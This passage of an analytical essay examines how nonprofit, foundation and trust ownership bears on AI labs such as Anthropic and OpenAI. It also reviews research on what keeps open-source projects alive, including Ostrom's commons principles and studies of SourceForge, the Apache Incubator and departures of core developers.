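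PyTorch fits the theory better if the theory also covers the owner's future decisions. PyTorch's users include some of the world's most capable engineers, who can read and test every line of code but can't inspect those decisions. Chip makers probably worried about them while Meta controlled the project, and the rise in their contributions after the handover fits this version of the theory. The attack on XZ Utils fits it too, because being able to inspect something is of limited use without the time to do it, and almost nobody examined the suspicious files although anyone could have.

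Hansmann distinguished nonprofits controlled by their donors or customers from those whose boards choose their own successors. The Linux Foundation is closer to the first kind. Its corporate members don't have to rely on the nondistribution constraint alone, because they sit on the board and can monitor how the foundation spends its money. Someone who gives $50 to the Python Software Foundation relies on the constraint more.

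A closed lab fits the theory much better. A customer can quickly find out whether a model writes good code, but can't tell whether it would behave badly in rare circumstances or whether the company ignored an alarming test result. The people most at risk may not be customers. If this were the only consideration, labs would probably be nonprofits more often than software stewards are.

Most AI labs are not nonprofits, probably because nonprofits have trouble raising capital, one of the costs Hansmann lists. Donations to OpenAI, for example, fell far short of what its founders needed. Hansmann's theory explains both why the founders wanted a nonprofit in control and why they turned to investors. The theory is limited, though, because profit is only one reason to take risks. Researchers at a nonprofit lab may also rush because they want to be first or believe that a rival would be more careless.

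Anthropic's trust applies Hansmann's remedy to its five trustees instead of the whole company, so they gain nothing from a rising share price. But they must rely on the founders and their staff for most of what they know about the models. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, each founder's stake would be worth about $21 billion, or about $4 billion after the promised gifts.

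Letting outsiders inspect a model would address the problem more directly, since contract failure is less severe when someone independent can judge quality. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but will adopt further measures to pace AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. Evaluators with full access and the freedom to publish would give buyers and the public some of the protection that programmers get from open code, and would also make the trustees' job easier.

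### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has more than a century of experience with foundations that control large businesses. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of its shares. Scholars call these industrial foundations. Like Anthropic's trust, they have no owners who can demand higher profits.

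Foundation-owned companies seem to do well, though economists might expect them to drift. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies with foundation owners replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. Advocates cite the study to support the claim that foundation-owned companies are six times as likely to last 40 years. Earlier research found them about as profitable as ordinary companies.

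In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. Companies tended to perform better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the heavy overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Stokel-Walker names him and Zico Kolter as the foundation directors without a vote there.

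A foundation can win a confrontation with a company's board, as Novo Nordisk's did in October 2025. The company's chair and six other directors agreed to leave after the foundation demanded a bigger change to the board than they would accept. The foundation won because it had the votes and because nobody could move the company's factories and patents to a competitor within days. OpenAI's directors also had the votes in 2023, but they lacked that protection against a move to a competitor. At Novo Nordisk, the foundation's chair then became chair of the company, which reduced the separation between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen found useful.

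These results may not carry over to AI labs. Founders tend to give a foundation control of a company that has already succeeded, so the comparison may partly reflect which companies they chose to donate. The studies also measure whether companies survive and make money, not whether they turn down profitable products that could harm the public, so a lab could score well on both measures while taking serious risks. Many industrial companies grew slowly from their own profits, whereas labs have raised enormous sums from outside. Denmark also has a regulator and a special statute for these foundations, while US tax law generally prevents a private foundation from holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock, which makes American examples rare.

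Mozilla is the closest American case in software. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns all of the company that makes the Firefox browser, so no outside shareholder has been able to force a sale, and Firefox remains open source. But Firefox's share of the browser market has fallen from about 30% around 2010 to less than 3%. Most of the company's income comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine and also makes Chrome, the browser that overtook Firefox. In 2025 Mozilla's chief financial officer testified in a US antitrust case against Google that losing those payments could put Firefox out of business.

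Anthropic is similarly exposed. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares, so they can't outvote the founders or the trust, but they supply Anthropic's computing power and finance its growth. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Holding back a profitable model could put that money at risk even without a shareholder vote.

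## What makes shared projects last: the research

The Danish studies followed companies with a single controlling owner, while the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that many people share. She found that their users often kept them going for generations without dividing them into private property or handing them to the state. This contradicted the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that people sharing a pasture would each add animals until they ruined it.

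Communities don't always manage shared resources well. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States*, a version of her 2009 Nobel lecture, describes experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource. Simply letting them talk to each other led them to take less and earn more as a group.

### Eight principles, and how well they fit software

In her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. Most have a rough counterpart in software.

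| Principle | In plain words | A similar practice in software |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | A public list shows who may change the official code, though anyone may use it |
| Costs that match benefits | People who take more contribute more, under rules that suit local conditions | PyPI sells extra services to companies and keeps ordinary use free |
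| Shared rule-making | People affected by the rules can help change them | Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol |
| Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, watch the resource and each other | Maintainers review changes, and the history of the code is public |
| Graduated penalties | A first offence brings a mild penalty and repeated ones bring heavier penalties | A maintainer closes a poor pull request, then blocks an account that keeps sending them |
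| Cheap ways to settle disputes | People can resolve a quarrel quickly and locally | Contributors argue in public, then vote or let a lead maintainer decide |
| Freedom to organise | The government accepts the group's right to make its own rules | Courts enforce open-source licences, and EU law recognises stewards |
| Nested layers | Small groups handle local matters within larger ones | PyTorch's module maintainers look after parts of the code, under core maintainers |

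Shared rule-making is the design principle that fits open-source AI projects least well. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* describes it as including "most individuals affected by harvesting and protection rules". Most people affected by a decision about PyTorch are users, who have no vote.

A fishing village can turn strangers away or limit their catch, but an open-source licence lets anyone use the software. A project's boundaries and penalties therefore apply to contributors and have little effect on free riders. Users live all over the world, and many never learn which packages they depend on, so they can't talk to one another as the people in Ostrom's experiments did.

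The biggest difference between shared code and a shared pasture is that code doesn't wear out with use. Ostrom's principles mostly help people limit what they take, while a software project has to persuade people to contribute. When too few people contribute, the result is what Ostrom and her colleague Charlotte Hess called "collective inaction" (Yin, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2022, *Open Source Software Sustainability*).

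### Survival and abandonment on SourceForge

Many studies of open source look only at famous projects, which have already survived. *Preliminary steps toward a general theory of Internet-based collective-action in digital information* (Schweik and English, 2013) instead covers nearly every project on SourceForge, then probably the largest site for hosting open-source code. It uses data on 107,747 projects from 2006 and 174,333 from 2009, and divides each project's life into the periods before and after its first public release.

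| Outcome in 2009 | Definition | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned before a first release | Published nothing and appeared inactive | 67,126 (39%) |
| Abandoned after a first release | Stopped before three releases of a useful product, or published them all within six months and then stopped | 53,450 (31%) |
| Successful after a first release | Published three meaningful releases that at least a few people found useful | 24,899 (14%) |
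| Unclear | Still active but not yet successful | 28,858 (17%) |

Among projects that had published something and had a clear outcome, about 32% succeeded. A two-person tool for a handful of biologists could count as a success, just as Linux did. The definition of success doesn't require a project to stay active after its third release. The abandonment figures include some student exercises that nobody meant to continue, so they overstate the failure rate of serious projects.

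Schweik and English invited 50,000 project administrators to take a survey to find out what set successful projects apart. Only 1,403, less than 3%, gave usable answers. Before the first release, successful projects tended to have leaders who put in a lot of work themselves and set clear goals. A statistical model based on such factors classified 71% of these projects correctly.

After the first release, the number of downloads was the strongest predictor of success, followed by bug reports, leadership and help from people outside the team. A model based on these factors classified 90% of projects correctly. Successful projects were also more likely to have small tasks ready for volunteers and some financial backing, though, as with security funding, healthy projects may attract money rather than result from it. Distance did not rule out success, since about half of the successful projects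 with several developers had collaborators on different continents, and many collaborators had rarely or never met.

Schweik and English argue that a larger user community helps cause success. That is plausible, since users report faults and sometimes become developers. But good software attracts users anyway, and the definition of success already requires a few users. The finding about leadership avoids this problem because a project has few users before its first release. However, it relies on administrators' descriptions of their own projects, and those whose projects succeeded may remember their plans as clearer than they were.

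The survey offers little support for Ostrom's principle of shared rule-making. In most projects, whether successful or abandoned, one leader, whom programmers call a "benevolent dictator", made the major decisions. But most of these teams had only one to three people, so they had little need for formal rules. Larger successful projects had slightly more formal governance, so the result is a poor guide for a project the size of PyTorch.

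### Forecasting who graduates from the Apache Incubator

The Apache Software Foundation puts new projects through a trial period called the Incubator, where each gets mentors and has to report regularly. A project graduates if it shows that it can publish releases and recruit developers, and otherwise it retires. Apache requires projects to hold most discussions on public mailing lists, so researchers can study a detailed record of each project and compare those that graduated with those that retired.

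In *Sustainability Forecasting for Apache Incubator Projects*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied 176 projects that graduated from the incubator and 46 that retired. For each month they drew two networks, one linking people who answered each other's emails and the other linking people who changed the same files. They combined measures of these networks with simpler ones, such as the number of emails and the longest gaps in activity. They trained a neural network on 80% of the projects and tested it on the rest.

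Eight months into incubation, the model predicted the outcome correctly 93% of the time. Always predicting graduation would have been correct about 79% of the time, so the model eliminated roughly two-thirds of those errors. The projects most likely to graduate had a fairly small, focused group writing code and a wider group joining discussions. Some projects could still graduate after a decline. Commons RDF, a library for handling linked data, did so after falling from 27 active developers to four.

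Combining measures seems to matter. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software* (2023) followed projects for a year and found that single indicators, taken out of context, did not identify which projects would last.

In 2022, Yin and colleagues also studied the projects' rules, searching 1.2 million emails from 253 projects for sentences that stated a rule or norm. One email, for example, announced that a vote would stay open for 72 hours and needed at least three votes in favour. The researchers trained a program to find these sentences, but in a test, about a third of the sentences it picked out did not state a rule or norm, and it missed about a third of those that did.

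Projects that graduated discussed rules more, but they also exchanged more email overall. Projects that retired talked more about mentoring, perhaps because they asked for help once they were in trouble. Some discussions led to changes. In 2016 a developer on Airflow, a tool for scheduling data processing, complained that Apache's testing system hindered volunteers and proposed an alternative. The group checked that Apache's policies allowed it and then switched.

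Yin and colleagues also tested whether talk about rules came before changes in how people worked. They used Granger causality tests to check whether adding the previous two months of rule discussion to data on past coding improved a forecast of the current month's coding. They ran 72 tests, some in the reverse direction, and 31 gave a significant result. Despite their name, these tests don't establish cause. An approaching release, for example, could prompt a project both to discuss voting rules and to write more code. The tests also don't show how large an effect is, or whether it is good or bad.

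Graduation is also an imperfect measure of whether a project lasts. Apache's committees judge projects partly on whether they have an active community, and the models measure emails and activity, so the models may be forecasting the committees' opinion as much as a project's future. Apache MXNet, a deep-learning library that Amazon had backed, graduated in 2022 but retired a year later. A failed project's code can also survive elsewhere. When Eclipse SmartHome, a home-automation project, ended at the Eclipse Foundation, the openHAB project took over its code.

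The patterns also don't carry over well from one foundation to another. Ashok, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability*, compared Apache with the Eclipse Foundation and OSGeo, which supports mapping software. They scored forecasts out of 100 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Models trained and tested within one foundation scored 96 for Apache and 90 for Eclipse. The best Apache-trained model scored only 71 on Eclipse projects, which is lower than the score of about 83 for simply predicting that every project would graduate, as 142 of the 161 did.

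At both Apache and Eclipse, projects were more likely to graduate if the same people kept taking part in discussions from month to month. A mentor could treat turnover among participants as an early warning, even without knowing whether it keeps projects from graduating. The Apache Software Foundation said in *Research into Past Apache Incubator Projects Reveals Patterns for Success* that the work could help it improve its support for new projects.

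### When the core developers leave

Researchers measure a project's dependence on a few people with the "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it from who had created and changed each file. For instance, if one person was the main author of 60 of a project's 100 files, the truck factor would be one.

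One study examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor, the number of developers whose departure would stall a project, was one in 57% of them and two in another 25%. In 315 projects, or 16%, every core developer had left, which the researchers defined as making no changes for at least a year. New core developers took over in 128 of those projects, or 41%. The other 187, nearly one in ten of the whole sample, had not replaced their core developers.

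In 86% of the recoveries, a single successor revived the project, so many of these projects probably remained just as dependent on one person. About two-thirds of the successors arrived within a year. In 52% of the recovered projects, all the new core developers had contributed before, while 41% relied on complete newcomers.

The researchers surveyed the successors and received 33 replies. The most common reason for taking over was that they used the software themselves. Lack of time was the obstacle they mentioned most often, but five said they had trouble getting access to the main repository, in some cases because the previous maintainers had disappeared. A foundation that holds a project's accounts could give a successor access, though it would still have to find someone willing and trustworthy. The researchers counted any successor as a recovery, even one with bad intentions like the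 attacker at XZ Utils.

Some developers who leave a project later come back. *Myth* (2024) describes a study by Calefato and colleagues of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped for a year or more. Those who left had a 35% to 55% chance of returning.

Losing even some core developers can slow a project down. Chen, Stol and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Core Contributor Disengagement Impact Open Source Project Activity?*, studied 50,804 GitHub projects and more than 35 million pull requests. They defined core developers as those who made the top 80% of a project's commits. They compared what happened next in each project that lost core developers and in up to five matched projects that had shown similar activity over the previous twelve weeks but lost nobody at that time.

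When people who had made a large share of the commits left, projects merged fewer pull requests and accepted a smaller proportion of them. When long-serving developers left, those two measures fell less, but the remaining team took longer to merge changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the long-serving developers took unwritten knowledge with them. The matching makes this better evidence of cause than the Apache studies, but it can't rule out a hidden event that affects both departures and project performance, such as a company quietly deciding to withdraw its staff and support.

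### Does joining a foundation help?

The Apache studies can't show whether joining a foundation helps a project last, because every project in them had already joined one. Ashok and colleagues did include 21 projects from outside the foundations. Five of these counted as successful, while 205 of 262 Apache projects graduated. But the outside projects came from another research team's list, which defined success differently, so the gap can't be used to judge whether joining helps.

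Even with identical definitions, selection bias would distort the comparison. Suppose 50 healthy projects each have an 80% chance of lasting five years, and 50 struggling ones each have a 30% chance. A foundation admits only the healthy projects and does nothing for them. On average, 40 of its 50 projects would survive, compared with 15 of the 50 outside, so the foundation would appear to have raised survival by 50 percentage points.

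The bias can also make a foundation look worse than it is, if it takes in many projects that are losing support. Some companies donate projects they no longer want to pay for, and a maintainer may donate one because he expects to leave, as Ludwig's maintainer did.

Little research addresses the question more directly, and the findings are mixed. In a thesis on how open-source projects evolve, de Waard found that contributors stayed longer in projects sponsored by nonprofits than in those sponsored by companies, but this may be because people who like community-run projects choose to join them. The thesis also found that a change of ownership had no significant effect on the other participating organisations. Yue and Nagle's results for PyTorch were similar, except among chip makers.

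The *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) suggests why a neutral foundation might help. Companies bring staff and equipment, and projects that involve them tend to be larger. But when companies use those resources to control a project, it becomes less open, which can put off volunteers and other organisations. A foundation could reduce that risk by limiting any one company's votes, though the review doesn't test whether foundations do so.

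A better study would follow projects that a foundation narrowly accepted and projects it narrowly rejected. The two groups would start out in similar health, so a later difference in survival would be much stronger evidence of the foundation's effect.

### How strong the evidence is for each condition

| Condition | Evidence that it helps projects last | Tested on AI projects in particular? |
|---|---|---|
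| Several people can maintain the code | Fairly strong. Avelino and colleagues found that most projects that lost all their core developers did not recover, and Chen and colleagues found that departures slow work | No |
| Leaders work hard and set clear goals | Moderate. Schweik and English found this in both sets of data, but can't rule out faulty memories | No |
| Users and contributors stay active | Strong as a forecast, weak as a cause. It recurs on SourceForge, at Apache and at Eclipse | No |
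| The project has financial backing | Weak to moderate. Healthy projects may attract the money | No |
| People discuss and agree on rules | Weak. Projects that graduated from Apache did more of this, but also sent more email | No |
| No single company is in control | Moderate for companies that fear losing their investment, weak for everyone else | Yes, on PyTorch |
| The project belongs to a foundation | Weak. Selection bias affects most comparisons | Only on PyTorch, where joining and Meta's loss of control happened together |

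The broader studies chose projects by hosting site or foundation, so they don't separate out any AI software they include. AI projects are likely to differ in some ways. A deep-learning library has to keep up with new chips, which takes engineers whom few volunteer groups could replace. PyTorch would probably survive losing any one person more easily than most of the projects Avelino studied, but it is more vulnerable to Meta reassigning a whole team.

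Some of the warning signs may also be becoming less reliable. Schweik and English's data came from a time when a download usually meant a person wanted the software. Many downloads now come from automated systems, and AI agents can send pull requests to a project nobody maintains. A project could therefore look active on several of these measures even as the number of people able to maintain it falls to one.
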